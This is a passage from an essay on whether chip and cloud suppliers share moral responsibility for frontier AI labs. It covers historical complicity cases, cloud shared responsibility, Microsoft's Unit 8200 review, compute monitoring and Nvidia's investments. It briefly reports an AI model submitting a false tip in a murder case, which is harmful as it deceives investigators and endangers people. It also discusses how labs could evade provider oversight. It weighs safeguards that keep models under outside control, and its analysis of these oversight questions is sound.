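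Dow stopped making napalm in 1969 after a competitor won the contract, and the bombing continued. This supports the claim that Dow was replaceable. It also suggests that giving up the contract earlier would have cost Dow little, since it lost the contract anyway and prospered.

People still disagree about Dow in a way they don't about Topf. Someone who thinks the Vietnam War was just may regard napalm as a terrible but legitimate weapon. Someone who thinks the military used it with reckless disregard for civilians will find Dow's answer weak, because suppliers still have a duty to think about what their customers are doing. A democratic government's approval is some evidence that a sale is acceptable, but it isn't proof, as the arms sales for the war in Yemen show.

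### Mexico's case against the gunmakers

Mexico has strict gun laws, but traffickers smuggle in huge numbers of guns from the United States. In 2021 the Mexican government sued seven American gunmakers and a distributor, claiming that they knowingly supplied dealers who sold to the traffickers. It also alleged that the makers had failed to control how dealers sold their guns, and had designed and marketed some models to appeal to drug cartels.

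In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against gunmakers. A 2005 law protects gunmakers from most claims over crimes committed with their products, and Mexico could get around it only by showing that the makers had helped dealers break the law. In the Court's opinion, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a manufacturer does not become an independent dealer's accomplice merely by failing to keep that dealer within the law. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added in a separate opinion that Mexico had not said which dealers had broken the law. Howe (2025), in *Justices reject Mexico’s suit against gun manufacturers*, reports that she concluded Mexico was blaming an industry for practices that "legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit".

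Causal distance was a major factor here. The gunmakers sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, some of whom sold to traffickers. Van Anraat dealt with a single customer and knew what that customer was doing. ASML and TSMC are in roughly the gunmakers' position, and so is Nvidia when it sells to a reseller it knows little about. A cloud firm that hosts a lab's training run is not in that position, because it deals directly with the lab.

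A supplier can't rely on this ruling if it knows which customer is the problem. In 1943 the same court upheld the conviction of Direct Sales, a mail-order drug company that had sold a small-town doctor thousands of morphine tablets a month, when an ordinary doctor would have needed a few hundred a year. Morphine was legal and the doctor was licensed to buy it, but the company had offered discounts for large orders and kept selling after the authorities warned it about its trade. The size of the orders was stronger evidence against the supplier than it had been in the Zyklon B case, because no honest doctor could have used so much morphine.

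The gunmakers' moral position is weaker than their legal victory suggests. If Mexico was right that they could tell from police traces which dealers kept supplying traffickers, they could have stopped selling to those dealers while still supplying everyone else. The 2005 law protects them from lawsuits over choosing to continue those sales, but it doesn't morally justify that choice.

### The factors that recur

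The suppliers differed most in how much they knew and in whether they adapted the product. All of them kept selling after they had some reason to stop, though the reason was much clearer in some cases.

| Supplier | Knowledge of the wrong | Customization | Supply after warning | Could it refuse? | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesch and Weinbacher | Yes, the court found | None to the gas, but Tesch allegedly advised on killing people with it | Yes | Yes, though Weinbacher pleaded fear of the Gestapo | Death sentences |
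| Topf and Sons | Yes, among its engineers | Extensive | Yes | Yes | Soviet sentences for staff, none for the surviving owner |
| IBM and Dehomag | Persecution, yes; murder, disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least before the war | No ruling on the facts |
| Van Anraat | Yes | None | Yes | Yes, as others did | 16½ years in prison |
| Dow | Yes, once reports of civilian burns spread | Made to a military formula | Yes | Yes | No charges over napalm |
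| Cisco | Alleged | Alleged, denied | Alleged | Yes | Dismissed without a trial |
| Gunmakers | General, not of particular sales | Alleged, in design and marketing | Alleged | Yes, by dropping dealers | Suit barred |

Knowledge mattered most in the criminal trials. Van Anraat went to prison even though he hadn't customized his product, and the IG Farben directors escaped conviction over the gas because prosecutors couldn't prove what they knew. Customization matters mainly as evidence of knowledge, since a company can't easily design a tool for finding Falun Gong members without learning that someone wants to find them. It also makes the supplier harder to replace, because a rival would have to repeat the work.

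A supplier that has been warned can no longer plead ignorance and must choose whether to keep supplying. How free that choice is depends on whether it can refuse. A real threat from the Gestapo would have reduced Weinbacher's blame, though even then he might have found a way to avoid filling the SS's orders. Most of the other suppliers would have lost only money by refusing, and often not much.

The outcomes in the last column have little to do with the rest of the table. They depended on who won a war, whether the owner reached West Germany, how long the victims took to sue and what Congress had written into a statute. A chip company can learn a good deal from these decisions about its risk of being sued, but less about how it should behave.

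### Customers who mean no harm

Comparing Nvidia to Tesch would be unfair. Tesch's customer, the SS, was deliberately murdering people, and nobody who learned of it could have honestly thought it right. An AI lab intends to build something useful, and many informed people think it should. An executive who sells to one can therefore believe in good faith that the customer is doing nothing wrong. That belief reduces the executive's blame, unless it comes from avoiding the evidence.

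The suppliers' knowledge was different too. Tesch and van Anraat knew that killings were happening, while a lab's supplier can know only that there is some chance of a catastrophe. That doesn't rule out responsibility, because the appeal judges in both the Dutch and the Cisco cases accepted that someone can be an accomplice while knowing only of a probability that the customer would commit a crime. But an accident at a lab might not be a crime, so these cases are of little help here. The moral argument has to rest on the wrong of exposing people to unjustified risk, which Smith's roulette player commits even when the chamber is empty.

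The moral significance of customization also depends on the customer's purpose. Topf's engineers adapted their ovens for mass murder, whereas a chipmaker that adapts an accelerator to a lab's model is only making the model train faster. This work shows that the chipmaker knows its customer and contributes a great deal, but the chipmaker is helping with a wrong only if building the model is itself wrong.

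Some of these lessons do apply to chip and cloud suppliers. A supplier that knows a customer is dangerous, whether through malice or recklessness, can't excuse a sale by pointing out that the product has lawful uses or that a competitor would sell it instead. People with the power to stop a supply are more responsible than those without it, so a chief executive who approves a sale is more responsible than an engineer who installs the racks. Refusing is also easier for today's chip companies than it was for anyone who sold to the SS.

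The lesson about warnings is the hardest to apply to frontier AI. Van Anraat's excuses became weaker with every gas attack, because each attack showed what his customer did with the chemical. Suppliers of frontier AI may get warnings from smaller accidents. But if the critics' worst fears are right, the first clear proof could be the catastrophe itself, and refusing the next order would then be pointless. A supplier would have to decide beforehand, using forecasts that people can reasonably dispute rather than reports of past events.

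Dow is a closer comparison than Tesch. Its customer, the military, was lawful, believed it was doing right, and foresaw but did not want harm to civilians. Dow could still have asked whether the military was taking enough care to avoid that harm. It had little money at stake, and because it was a willing supplier of a product the military needed, it would probably have got an answer. A lab's suppliers can ask the same question about the lab before anyone gets hurt.

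## Is a cloud provider a neutral utility?

A lab's cloud provider is usually the supplier best placed to ask whether the lab is taking enough care. But cloud contracts treat what customers run as mostly the customers' business. They follow the shared-responsibility model, in which the provider and the customer divide the work of keeping a system secure.

### Who secures what

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes Amazon responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" it. Amazon guards the buildings, maintains the hardware and runs the software that divides each machine among customers. A customer who rents a basic virtual server has to update its operating system, set up its firewall and protect the programs and data on it.

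A cloud provider and its customer share responsibility for security, and the provider's share grows as it runs more of the service. A customer can rent plain servers (infrastructure as a service), build on tools that the provider runs (platform as a service) or subscribe to a finished application (software as a service). With Amazon's storage service S3, for example, Amazon looks after the operating system, and the customer mainly has to manage its data and decide who can access it.

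Microsoft has extended this scheme to AI by dividing an AI system into three layers. The platform runs the model and should filter out harmful requests and answers. The application is the program people use to reach the model, and the usage layer covers what they do with it. A company that subscribes to Microsoft's Copilot assistant leaves Microsoft responsible for most of the first two layers but still has to train its staff and set rules for them. Microsoft recommends starting with products like Copilot because they leave the customer with the least responsibility. This advice is sensible for a small firm, and it also helps Microsoft sell Copilot.

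Amazon had not published an AI version of its shared responsibility model by May 2026, according to CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). CoSAI is an industry coalition whose founders include Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Its framework assigns exactly one accountable party to each component of a system. In one example, an attacker tricks a company's chatbot into revealing personal details from a database. The model's maker is accountable for how easy the model is to trick, and the cloud provider for stopping the damage from spreading to other customers. The application's developer is accountable for letting the chatbot reach the details, and the company that deployed the chatbot for deciding which data it could use.

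A frontier lab mostly rents infrastructure, so under this division of responsibility the lab is responsible for nearly everything. The provider is therefore assigned the least responsibility in the business where it contributes most to frontier AI. A small firm using Copilot gets Microsoft's safety filters as part of the product, while a lab training a model on 100,000 rented accelerators has to provide its own safeguards.

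### People outside the contract

Cloud firms designed the shared-responsibility model to protect customers from hackers and from their own mistakes, but the worry about frontier AI is that the customer will endanger other people. CoSAI lists eight roles in an AI system, from supplying data to using the finished product, and none of them covers people who never use the system but are harmed by it. One of its tables gives "existential risk" as a reason for an emergency shutdown and leaves the decision to a security chief or another executive. CoSAI doesn't specify whether this means a risk to the company or to everybody.

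Two parties can't sign away what they owe to a third. A landlord who rents a workshop to a fireworks maker may agree with him that fire safety is the tenant's job, and the neighbors benefit if the tenant does it well. But if the landlord sees gunpowder stacked beside the boiler, he can't tell the neighbors that it was none of his business. Similarly, under common law, someone who hires a contractor for especially dangerous work may still be liable to injured bystanders, whatever the contract says.

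The best argument for naming a single accountable party is that when everyone is responsible for safety, each may leave it to the others. CoSAI describes companies blaming one another after an incident while nobody fixes the problem. But a lab can have primary responsibility while its provider has a backup duty to check that the lab is capable of meeting it, and to act on signs that it isn't. *The Shared Responsibility Model for Responsible AI*, from the IT professionals' association ISACA, recommends the cloud model as a blueprint for ethical accountability as well. The model could serve that purpose if companies treated it as a list of who has primary responsibility for each task, rather than a complete list of their duties.

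Microsoft evidently accepts some duties that no customer assigned to it. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* commits the company to looking for human rights harms that it may cause, contribute to or be linked with through its business relationships. The people whose rights are at risk are often not its customers.

### The case for neutrality

Cloud providers have good reasons not to supervise their customers too closely. Hospitals keep medical records on rented machines, and law firms keep their clients' secrets on them. A provider that searched these files for wrongdoing would be a threat to people who had done nothing wrong. Heim and colleagues, who want providers to help regulate AI, still reject giving them direct access to customers' code and data.

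Access matters too, because a few companies own most of the world's compute, and a lab that they all refused might have no other supplier. Some of these companies also compete with the labs they host. A provider with the power to turn away unsafe customers might judge its strongest rival unsafe for commercial reasons.

A cloud provider's power to cut off customers can also become a kind of private censorship. Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks in 2010 and the social network Parler in 2021, and few people approved of both decisions. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, asks where such refusals would end, and whether a company that can refuse to host a government's surveillance program should also worry about what the government does with Word and Excel. Berger, a legal scholar, thinks technology companies have a duty not to shut down lawful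 and justified programs, but he wants them to refuse abusive ones because courts and internal watchdogs tend to defer to security agencies, especially in wartime.

The same worry applies to frontier AI. It may seem wrong for a cloud executive to forbid a training run that no legislature has forbidden. But the executive has no democratic mandate to approve the run either, and the people it may endanger had no say in the contract. A provider that stays neutral avoids exercising arbitrary power itself, but it leaves the lab free to decide for everyone else.

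### The common carrier's bargain

Common carriers, such as railroads and traditional telephone companies, are businesses that the law requires to serve the public at large. In the United States, a telephone carrier must provide service on reasonable request, charge just and reasonable rates, and not discriminate unjustly between customers. In return, it is mostly not liable for what people say on the line. In 1974, New York's highest court ruled that a telephone company had not defamed a bishop when one of its customers used leased equipment to play recorded accusations against him to callers.

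Cloud providers want a common carrier's freedom from responsibility for what its customers do, without the duty to serve everyone on equal terms. They choose their customers, negotiate prices in private and decide who waits when chips are scarce. Their acceptable-use policies forbid some legal activities. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell their own AI models. Companies that do all this can hardly claim to be neutral in the way a telephone company is when it only carries calls.

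Cloud providers also haven't always stayed neutral. In 2017 Microsoft proposed that technology companies become a "Digital Switzerland" and take no government's side in a cyberattack. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Microsoft helped defend the Ukrainian government's networks, as Heim and colleagues recount. Many people would call that the right decision, but a company that makes such decisions can't also claim to be unable to judge its customers.

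Being free to refuse customers doesn't make a provider complicit in what they do. Shops can refuse customers too, and nobody blames a shop for everything people do with their purchases. But a provider with that freedom can't claim it had no choice, the defence that got the technician Drosihn acquitted in the Zyklon B trial.

Even real common carriers have safety duties. American railroads would rather not carry chlorine, because a ruptured tank car could kill many people, but their regulator has held that they must. The government also regulates the tank cars and how railroads handle them. If lawmakers declared compute a public utility, a lab could demand service, but its provider would probably have to follow comparable safety rules. Hardly any such rules exist for training frontier models, so a provider that calls itself a utility today is relying on oversight that no regulator has been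 assigned to provide.

The comparison to a utility suits a small customer who rents a server on standard terms and never meets the provider, but not a lab whose cluster took months to negotiate and fills several buildings.

### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for compute providers. As securers, they would protect models from theft. As record keepers, they would log how much compute each customer used, so that investigators could trace a dangerous model afterward. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and compare what labs report with what the machines are doing. As enforcers, they would limit or cut off customers who broke the rules.

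Cloud providers already have much of the information they would need to tell whether a customer is training a large model or serving one to the public. They know from billing how many chips a customer has and for how long. Most also monitor the power their machines draw and the traffic between them, and some record how hard each chip is working. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy and exchanging data in characteristic patterns, with little traffic to or from the internet, whereas a model answering the public's questions generates internet traffic constantly.

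The provider can also estimate how much computing a customer has done. Suppose a lab rents 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and Heim and colleagues assume that a training run achieves 34 percent of the maximum:

40,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.34 × 7.8 million ≈ 10²⁶ operations

A 2023 US executive order required labs to report training runs that reached that size. The result is an upper limit for any single model, because the lab might have trained several smaller ones. To find out, the provider could ask the lab and check its answer against the traffic and power readings.

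These methods can fail. In one experiment, software identified with 95 percent accuracy which of ten types of AI model was running. But researchers mostly test programs they run themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and real customers are less predictable. Even a 5 percent error rate would be too high if every mistake meant reporting an innocent company to the government. A lab could also disguise its work, though this would waste expensive computing time, or split it among providers that don't share information. And as algorithms improve, a dangerous model may need less compute than any fixed threshold.

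These measurements can show a provider that a lab is training an enormous model, but not what the model is learning or whether the lab has tested it for dangerous abilities. This is their most serious limit, so for now the provider has to ask the lab whether the model is safe. Special hardware may eventually let a lab prove that it ran a particular test without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues were hopeful about this approach, known as confidential computing, but in 2024 nobody had fully proved it in commercial use.

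A cloud provider may also not want to know what a lab is doing. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider with close financial ties to a lab has an unusually strong incentive to help the lab file false reports, since both profit from rapid progress. In such cases they recommend more outside scrutiny, whistleblower protections and perhaps limits on the partnerships.

Governments have adopted little of this scheme. The 2023 order told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report any that trained very large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, when the department's rule was still a proposal. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required operators of large clusters to check customers training very large models and be able to shut down their work, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law he signed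 a year later regulates the labs, and the EU's AI Act also puts its duties for general-purpose models on their developers.

Cloud providers can act before a law requires them to. They already keep many of the records and control the machines, and Heim and colleagues point out that providers could add safety requirements to their terms of service.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Such terms can be hard to enforce, as Microsoft learned in 2025. Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, had been intercepting Palestinians' phone calls in Gaza and the West Bank. From 2022 it reportedly stored the recordings on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, because it lacked the storage for an entire population's calls. By July 2025, according to Berger, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data.

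Microsoft's employees had already been asking about its work for the Israeli military. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of them, examined documents and hired an outside firm. It said it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms. It added that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own machines or what happened in the ministry's government cloud, which other companies provided.

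On August 6 *The Guardian* and two Israeli news outlets reported on the phone calls. *Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) says the unit had used a customized part of Azure. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, and explained that the new allegations were more precise. Microsoft's standard terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians.

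The investigators studied Microsoft's financial records, internal documents and messages, without opening any of the ministry's files. They found evidence that supported parts of the story, including how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued. Smith thanked *The Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft couldn't see because of its privacy promises.

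Microsoft's privacy promises explain only part of what it missed. The second review respected the same promises and still found evidence in the company's own records, though by then journalists had told the investigators what to look for. The mistake in the May review could have been an honest one, since a storage bill doesn't show that the files are phone calls. But when an intelligence agency wants thousands of terabytes, its provider has reason to ask what they are for. Microsoft could also have asked in person. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* mentions a meeting between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the unit's commander at the time.

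Cutting off the service seems to have done little to stop the surveillance. The unit apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF’s access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Amazon didn't respond to *The Guardian*'s questions. Israeli military officials told reporters that they had lost no operational capability. They had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the unit had weeks to prepare. Microsoft at least stopped contributing to the surveillance, and any company that took over the recordings would have known what they were from the news coverage.

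In its final report in June 2026, Microsoft said the factual findings hadn't changed. It promised closer human rights checks before signing national security contracts, and periodic reviews of how its policies apply when circumstances change. It had also set up a way for employees to report concerns anonymously. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* objects that nobody examined what the data contained. The objection is fair, because Microsoft can't know how much surveillance it supported without looking at the data. But if its staff had listened to the calls, they would have invaded the same Palestinians' privacy again. Microsoft could instead have made further service depend on a full explanation from the ministry, checked by an independent expert.

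Smith wrote to employees that "we decide what products and services to offer to our customers." A common carrier could not claim that discretion, but cloud firms do have it, whether the customer is an AI lab or an army.

### Nadella's advice and the provider's part

A year later, in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) argued that businesses remain responsible for what a model does on their behalf, whatever its maker assures them. He advised them to treat a model like an employee with access to important systems, who may make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. AI labs had recently disclosed a series of incidents, including one in which an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a murder case, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for 'Emergency Brake' on Advanced AI* (2026).

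Nadella wants companies to put controls outside the model, where it can't change them. No model should check its own work, he argues, and every important action should leave a record that people can read and the model can't alter. An authorized person should be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. He also wants companies to tell those affected when something goes wrong and to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. His advice not to depend on a single model is good, though it also suits Microsoft, which sells access to many.

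Nadella does not explicitly assign any duties to the cloud host. His advice is for businesses that have already installed a model. For months before that, the lab trains the model, tests it and may use it for its own research, often on a cloud provider's servers. During that time, no outside business can contain the model, and some of the worst accidents that critics fear could happen.

If a lab's assurances aren't enough for a bank that uses its model, they probably shouldn't be enough for the cloud provider that hosts it. The bank is more responsible in one respect, because it gives the model tasks and access to the bank's systems. But the provider controls the electricity and the network, so it can provide a way to shut the model down that doesn't depend on the lab's software. It could agree with the lab in advance on who may order a shutdown, and rehearse the procedure. It could also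 keep its own records of power use and network traffic where neither the lab nor the model could alter them.

A shutdown would not affect copies of the model that had already spread to other companies' machines. Closing the lab's whole account could also harm any hospitals and businesses that depend on its older models. Heim and colleagues found that providers can easily cut off a customer but can't yet single out one model without seeing the customer's code or data. The lab would have to help, perhaps by keeping its riskiest work on separate machines that the provider could switch off without closing the whole account.

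## Do investments and guarantees make suppliers partners in AI development?

A cloud provider that shut down a lab's machines might damage its own investment. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own shares in labs that rent their computers, and Nvidia owns shares in labs that run on its chips. The labs have promised to spend far more with these suppliers than the suppliers have invested in them. These investments are a form of vendor financing, in which a seller helps its customer pay, for example by lending money, buying shares or guaranteeing the customer's debts. Carmakers do this when they lend money to buyers, and people don't generally consider them partners in how the cars are used. But a carmaker is owed the same repayments wherever the buyer drives, while a supplier that owns part of a lab gains or loses with the lab's work.

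### Who owns what

Companies often announce these deals long before any money is paid. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a partnership with OpenAI to install at least 10 gigawatts of its systems (a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor). Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion as the work progressed, but the companies never signed a final contract for that sum. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a $30 billion investment from Nvidia instead.

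On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, its finance chief, Colette Kress, put the company's investment in frontier labs at nearly $50 billion. The company has kept buying shares. It spent $58.1 billion on them in the nine months to October 25, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to Osmonbekov's *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (2026). The total includes shares in firms that finance data centers and in other private companies, so the labs received only part of it. Nvidia can easily afford this, since it made a profit of $65.3 billion in the last three of those months alone.

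Some deals involve two suppliers. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion, while Anthropic would buy $30 billion of computing on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025).

| Supplier | Lab | Investment | How firm it is | What the lab agreed to buy |
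|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Nearly $50 billion | Paid by August 2026 | OpenAI: about $600 billion of Nvidia systems through 2030, some of it only planned |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27 percent of the company | Held as of October 2025 | $250 billion more of Azure, signed |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Up to $5 billion | Announced November 2025 | $30 billion of Azure |
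| Amazon | Anthropic | $13 billion, and up to $20 billion more | Paid, except for the last $20 billion, announced April 2026 | More than $100 billion of Amazon's cloud over ten years |
| Amazon | OpenAI | $15 billion, and $35 billion more | Announced February 2026, the larger part conditional | $100 billion more of Amazon's cloud over eight years |
| Google | Anthropic | 14 percent in early 2025, then $10 billion and up to $30 billion more | Stake held, new money announced April 2026, the larger part conditional | Access to as many as a million TPUs |
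| AMD | OpenAI | None; OpenAI may get up to 160 million AMD shares | Signed October 2025, earned in stages | Six gigawatts of AMD chips |

In AMD's deal, unlike the others, the customer can take a stake in the supplier. AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy AMD shares at a fixed price, here one cent each. OpenAI earns them in stages as it installs AMD's chips and as AMD's share price rises, and the last stage requires a price of $600. If OpenAI earned them all, it could own about a tenth of AMD. AMD gets no share of OpenAI's profits, so the warrants are more like a discount on the chips, paid for by AMD's other shareholders.

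### How the Ohio guarantee works

Nvidia's largest commitment to a lab is a guarantee rather than a stake. In August 2026 it agreed to support OpenAI's lease on the PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio. SB Energy, a company backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, is building the campus and will own and run it, and OpenAI will rent it for 20 years. Banks would be nervous about lending for such a project because OpenAI is a young company that might not last 20 years, so Nvidia has promised to cover some of the loss if OpenAI fails, up to a total of $105 billion.

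Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, explains that Nvidia can owe money under the guarantee only if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. SB Energy must then look for another tenant at the same price and, if it can't find one, try to sell. Nvidia pays only if the replacement lease or the sale brings in less than a guaranteed minimum, and it pays only the difference. OpenAI must then reimburse Nvidia for everything it has paid, according to Nvidia's regulatory filing, quoted in Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026).

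Suppose the guaranteed value is $20 billion, OpenAI defaults, no new tenant appears and SB Energy sells for $14 billion. These figures are invented.

$20 billion − $14 billion = $6 billion

Nvidia pays SB Energy $6 billion, and OpenAI then owes Nvidia the same amount. But a company that has just defaulted on its rent may not have the money. If OpenAI were bankrupt and its creditors got ten cents on the dollar, Nvidia would recover $600 million and lose $5.4 billion. If the sale had brought in $20 billion or more, Nvidia would have paid nothing.

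Dina describes this as backing the buildings and not OpenAI's rent. But Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, a Q&A about the deal, says the protection covers "defined portions of lease and power payments" as well as the value of the site. Fortune's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in 145 billion lower* (2026) describes it in much the same way.

Nvidia has signed the guarantee but hasn't had to pay anything. It takes effect as SB Energy completes each of nine phases, the first expected in the fiscal year that begins in early 2028, according to Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026). The amount then shrinks over each lease, and the guarantee ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. By November, Nvidia's guarantees for all its partners came to $118 billion, up from $108.5 billion a quarter earlier. That is the most it could owe, according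 to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Nvidia had made no payments under any of the guarantees by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

In return, Nvidia gets the exclusive right, with limited exceptions, to supply the 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment planned for the first half of the site. It may choose to extend its support to the second half. Nvidia (2026) also announced a $1.5 billion investment in OpenAI's landlord, SB Energy, whose other investors include SoftBank and OpenAI itself.

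Under its exclusive right, Nvidia expects each generation of its systems at the site to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion, and the campus could go through several generations in 20 years. Nvidia keeps about 75 percent of its revenue after the direct costs of making its products. On $150 billion, it would keep about $112 billion before salaries, research and taxes, more than the most it could lose on the guarantee. If OpenAI failed early, Nvidia would have sold fewer chips, but the guarantee would also cover fewer phases.

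### Nvidia's reply about circular financing

Critics call such deals circular financing because Nvidia's money or credit helps its customers buy from Nvidia. Nvidia's written answer about Ohio rejects the charge: "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." Kress raised the charge herself on the August call and said, "We see it differently." She argued that the labs have proven technology and soaring demand but are growing faster than their credit can support. She expected excellent returns from both the labs' business and their shares. She considered the risk limited because other customers could use the same computers if a lab failed.

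Financial critics worry that a slump in AI would hurt Nvidia through both its chip sales and its investments. The analyst James Kisner told Osmonbekov that the company is "double exposed".

The reply may reassure investors, but it makes Nvidia's moral position harder to defend. If the labs can't get enough compute on their own credit, as Kress argues, then Nvidia is making projects possible that lenders would otherwise refuse or shrink. It has also promised credit support to another frontier lab for nearly two gigawatts of capacity, and is working with six large investment firms to raise over $500 billion from outside investors. A chipmaker that sells for cash can sometimes argue that its customer could have bought similar chips from a rival. That argument is weaker for credit guarantees, because very few companies could put $105 billion of credit behind a single tenant. Microsoft and Google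 probably could, though, and both have their own reasons to support labs.

Kress also said that labs relying on Nvidia's finances would provide only about a quarter of its business next year. That is a small share to an investor, but since Nvidia expected its revenue to grow by about 70 percent, a quarter would be roughly $180 billion.

### What a supplier shares with a lab

To decide whether a joint venture exists, American courts usually look for an agreement, a common purpose, a shared financial interest and an equal right to control the work. Many also ask whether the parties share losses as well as profits.

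Sharing a company's profits doesn't by itself make an investor a partner. In *Martin v. Peyton* (1927), three investors had lent a struggling New York brokerage $2.5 million in securities in return for 40 percent of its profits, up to a limit. They could inspect its books, veto business they thought too speculative and later join the firm. New York's highest court still held that they were lenders, not partners, partly because they couldn't start a transaction or commit the firm to one. The court was deciding whether the brokerage's creditors could collect from the three men, not whether the men were to blame for anything the brokerage did. But the elements it looked for are a good guide to what a supplier and a lab have in common.

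Suppliers clearly share in the gains from these deals. As a shareholder, Nvidia profits when a lab becomes more valuable, and it also profits from the additional chips the lab buys. Similarly, it guarantees some neoclouds a minimum income from part of a data center and takes a share of what they earn above it. "In this model, we get paid twice," Kress told investors, once for the chips and again from the rent. That makes Nvidia something of a partner in the cloud business, although on the same call she described the company as a neutral partner to every neocloud.

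Suppliers also share a lab's losses, but only up to a limit. If a lab collapsed, its investors could lose their whole stake, and a guarantor might have to pay up to its cap. They would not have to pay the lab's other debts or compensate the people it had harmed, whereas each partner in an ordinary partnership can be liable for all of the firm's debts. Suppose an accident at a lab caused $1 trillion in damage and wiped out a supplier's $30 billion stake. The supplier would bear 3 percent of the loss, and strangers would bear most of the rest.

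Some of the suppliers' and AI developers' plans also overlap. In the November 2025 deal, Nvidia and Anthropic agreed to work together on engineering future chips and models. Anthropic's engineers also help Amazon design its Trainium chips. A supplier that guarantees a site for 20 years, expecting to refill it with several generations of chips, is counting on the tenant to keep building larger models or serving many more people.

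Nvidia lacks a partner's control over OpenAI's work. None of the terms Nvidia has disclosed gives it a say in what OpenAI trains, how OpenAI tests its models or when it releases them. The two companies also have different aims. OpenAI wants to beat Anthropic, but Nvidia has invested in both. Huang said of the labs in November 2025, "We run them all," and he has little reason to care which of them wins.

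Nvidia is therefore not a full co-venturer with OpenAI, but it has adopted a plan that OpenAI and Anthropic share, to build more capable models with ever more compute, and has backed it with its own money and credit. It is much closer to a partner than to an ordinary seller at the Ohio campus, where it helps finance the site, supplies the computers and owns part of the landlord.

Microsoft has come closer still to being a partner. Under the terms the two companies published in October 2025, OpenAI paid Microsoft a share of its revenue, and Microsoft could use OpenAI's models in its own products until 2032. Microsoft didn't run OpenAI, but it owned part of the company, rented it computing power and sold its models. A company in that position would find it hard to argue that the models were not its concern. AMD is at the other extreme, because it only gave a large customer a generous discount.

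### Does owning part of a lab add to the blame?

Bazargan-Forward's gun supplier seems worse if he takes a quarter of the loot than if he takes a flat fee. The victims lose the same amount either way, so the share matters mainly as evidence about the supplier. He needs the robbery to succeed, so he probably wants it to, and he may do a little more to help. If a supplier who took a flat fee also hoped the robbery would succeed and helped just as much, he would be nearly as bad.

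On this view, profiting from a lab isn't very blameworthy in itself. Millions of people indirectly own a tiny part of the labs because their pensions hold shares in Microsoft and Nvidia. Most of them have never thought about it and have no influence over what the labs do. A supplier that buys a large stake is different because it does so deliberately and helps the lab in the process.

How much a supplier's investment helps an AI lab depends on who sells the shares. If the supplier buys new shares from the lab, the lab can spend the money on compute and staff, so the supplier contributes funding as well as chips. If the supplier buys existing shares from an employee, the lab gets nothing directly, though demand for its shares may make it easier for the lab to raise money later.

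Whether the supplier shares the lab's purpose depends on what the lab is doing wrong. Suppose the accusation is that a lab skipped a safety test and somebody died. An investor had no reason to want that and would probably lose money by it, unlike Oderberg's Tom, who profited from the trafficking he financed. But if building frontier AI at today's pace is itself the wrong, as some critics say, the investor is much more like Tom, because its shares are valuable only if people expect the lab to build frontier models quickly. The investor and the lab may both sincerely hope that nothing terrible happens, so that hope doesn't show that their purposes differ.

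In Lepora and Goodin's formula, an investment or guarantee would increase the shared-purpose term, which is close to zero in a plain sale. But some of a guarantee's importance should not be counted again here, since it already counts toward the weight of the contribution by making a bigger project possible.

### Can an owner make a lab safer?

A supplier could answer that investing in a lab is better than only selling to it, because an owner can ask questions that a seller can't and might persuade the lab to slow down or test more carefully. A long-term investor also has a financial reason to try, since it would lose its stake if the lab ruined itself, while a seller already paid in cash would lose only future orders.

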